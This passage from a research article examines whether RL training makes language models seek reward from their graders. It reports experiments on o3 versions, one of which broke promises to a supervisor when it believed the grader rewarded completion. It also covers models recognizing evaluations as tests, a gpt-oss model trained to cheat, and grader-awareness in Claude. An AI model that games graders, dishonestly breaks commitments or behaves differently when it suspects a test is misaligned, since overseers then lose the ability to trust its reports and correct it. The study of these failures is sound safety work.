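$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Log odds make it possible to compare styles the model rarely uses with styles it nearly always uses.

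An earlier version of the method failed because it described only one preference at a time. Højmark and colleagues had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law favored a particular way of writing lists. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and followed it. Describing two opposing preferences removed this ambiguity. On short programming tasks, the new method correctly identified whether each of three specially trained models was trying to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership.

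Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but models can recognize this as a test. GPT-5.5 did, and it submitted the code that users preferred. A model that serves users could give this answer, but so could one that expects the test to reward serving them.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training continued. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

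One evaluation concerned honesty. The model had promised a supervisor not to do something, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other version, these were swapped.

| Version of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
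|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column applies the formula to the rounded percentages. Changing the model's belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version, compared with about 2 in the early version. The late model sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its chain of thought and still broke its promise. So it had a concept of honesty and could apply it to the situation, but its belief about the grader largely determined whether it acted honestly.

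Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues also measured an existing version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Evidence from inside models also supports this. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of the training episodes it sampled, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. When Anthropic steered Claude Fable 5's activations away from the representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its reward in training fell, so the model was using that representation.

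vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 results, but it suggests that this kind of training does not always produce reward-seeking. The o3 results also come mainly from coding tasks and from intermediate versions that the public never used.

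### Why more varied training may not help

Moving the coin in a few levels worked because running to the right then earned less reward than going to the coin. Højmark and colleagues point out that varying the training tasks in this way may not prevent reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will approve gets a high reward in every training task, however varied, so training can penalize it for predicting badly but not for seeking reward.

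Variety could even make reward-seeking more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how a trait spreads during training with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose that each possible answer $i$ either has a trait ($z_i = 1$) or doesn't ($z_i = 0$), and that a round of training multiplies the answer's probability by a factor proportional to $w_i$. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in how common the trait is:

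$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

The covariance is positive if training strengthens answers with the trait more than other answers. For example, suppose a model considers its grader in 20 percent of its answers, and $w$ averages 1.2 for those answers and 1 for the rest. After one round, it considers the grader in about 23 percent.

Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't cause higher reward. In a toy experiment, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* rewarded a simple policy only for the quality of its actions. A trait that did not affect the reward still became more common if it was positively correlated with quality, and less common if it was negatively correlated. If no action displayed the trait, its frequency didn't change, because training had nothing to select.

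The equation also explains why ordinary tasks fail to remove reward-seeking. If answers meant to please the grader score exactly as well as those meant to help the user, the covariance is zero and training favors neither. If the grader is sometimes wrong, answers meant to please it score higher on average, so training favors them. Randomizing 2 percent of the levels taught agents to go for the coin, and by the same logic a small share of tasks with flawed graders could teach a language model to seek high scores.

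Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a general framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reaches a similar conclusion. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety can make it dominate by the end. In the toy model, the variety required follows a simple power law.

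If a model trains for 100,000 episodes in one environment, a skill that works only there can be reinforced up to 100,000 times. If those episodes are split evenly across 1,000 environments, each local skill can be reinforced at most 100 times, but the habit of working out what the grader checks is useful in every environment and can still be reinforced up to 100,000 times.

However, trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy, so variety in tasks should strengthen it too. The framework explains why general strategies could replace narrow habits, but which general strategy does so depends on other factors, such as how often the graders are wrong and how common each strategy was at the start. Developers therefore can't assume that adding more kinds of tasks will produce the intended goal, and correcting graders may be a better use of their effort.

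### Sorting the failures by cause

The goal experiments only partly fit the categories from Go, because a system can both have a different aim and lack a concept, or it can have a concept that influences its behavior in the wrong way.

| Failure | Most likely cause | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Running past the coin | Different aim, possibly with no separate concept of the coin | Moves competently, but its value output ignores the coin |
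| Collecting unnecessary keys | Different aim | Still collects keys and opens chests skillfully |
| Over-optimizing a reward model | Concept missing from the judge | Measured score rises while the true reward falls |
| Emergent misalignment | Concept present, but training changed how the model acts on it | Changing shared features changes behavior |
| Reward-seeking in o3 | Different aim, with the concept of honesty present but often overridden | Behavior follows beliefs about the grader |
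| KataGo's lost loops | Faulty concept, with the right aim | More search often finds the winning move |

No published study seems to link a gap in learning connectivity, counting or cycles to a failure of goals. The proxies in these experiments involved direction, color, the number of keys, or the judgment of a grader. The keys task is the closest match, but its agents collected too many keys because doing so had been useful in training, not because they miscounted.

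Researchers could test for such a link by giving an agent a goal that depends on a global property. For example, they could reward an agent for enclosing animals in a fence and train it on small fences, which are almost always closed if they have enough posts. On a larger field, the agent might leave a gap and stop. If it repaired the gap when a sensor showed that the fence was open, it had the right goal but a faulty way of judging closure. If it ignored the sensor and added more posts elsewhere, the flaw in its concept of a loop would probably have become part of its goal.
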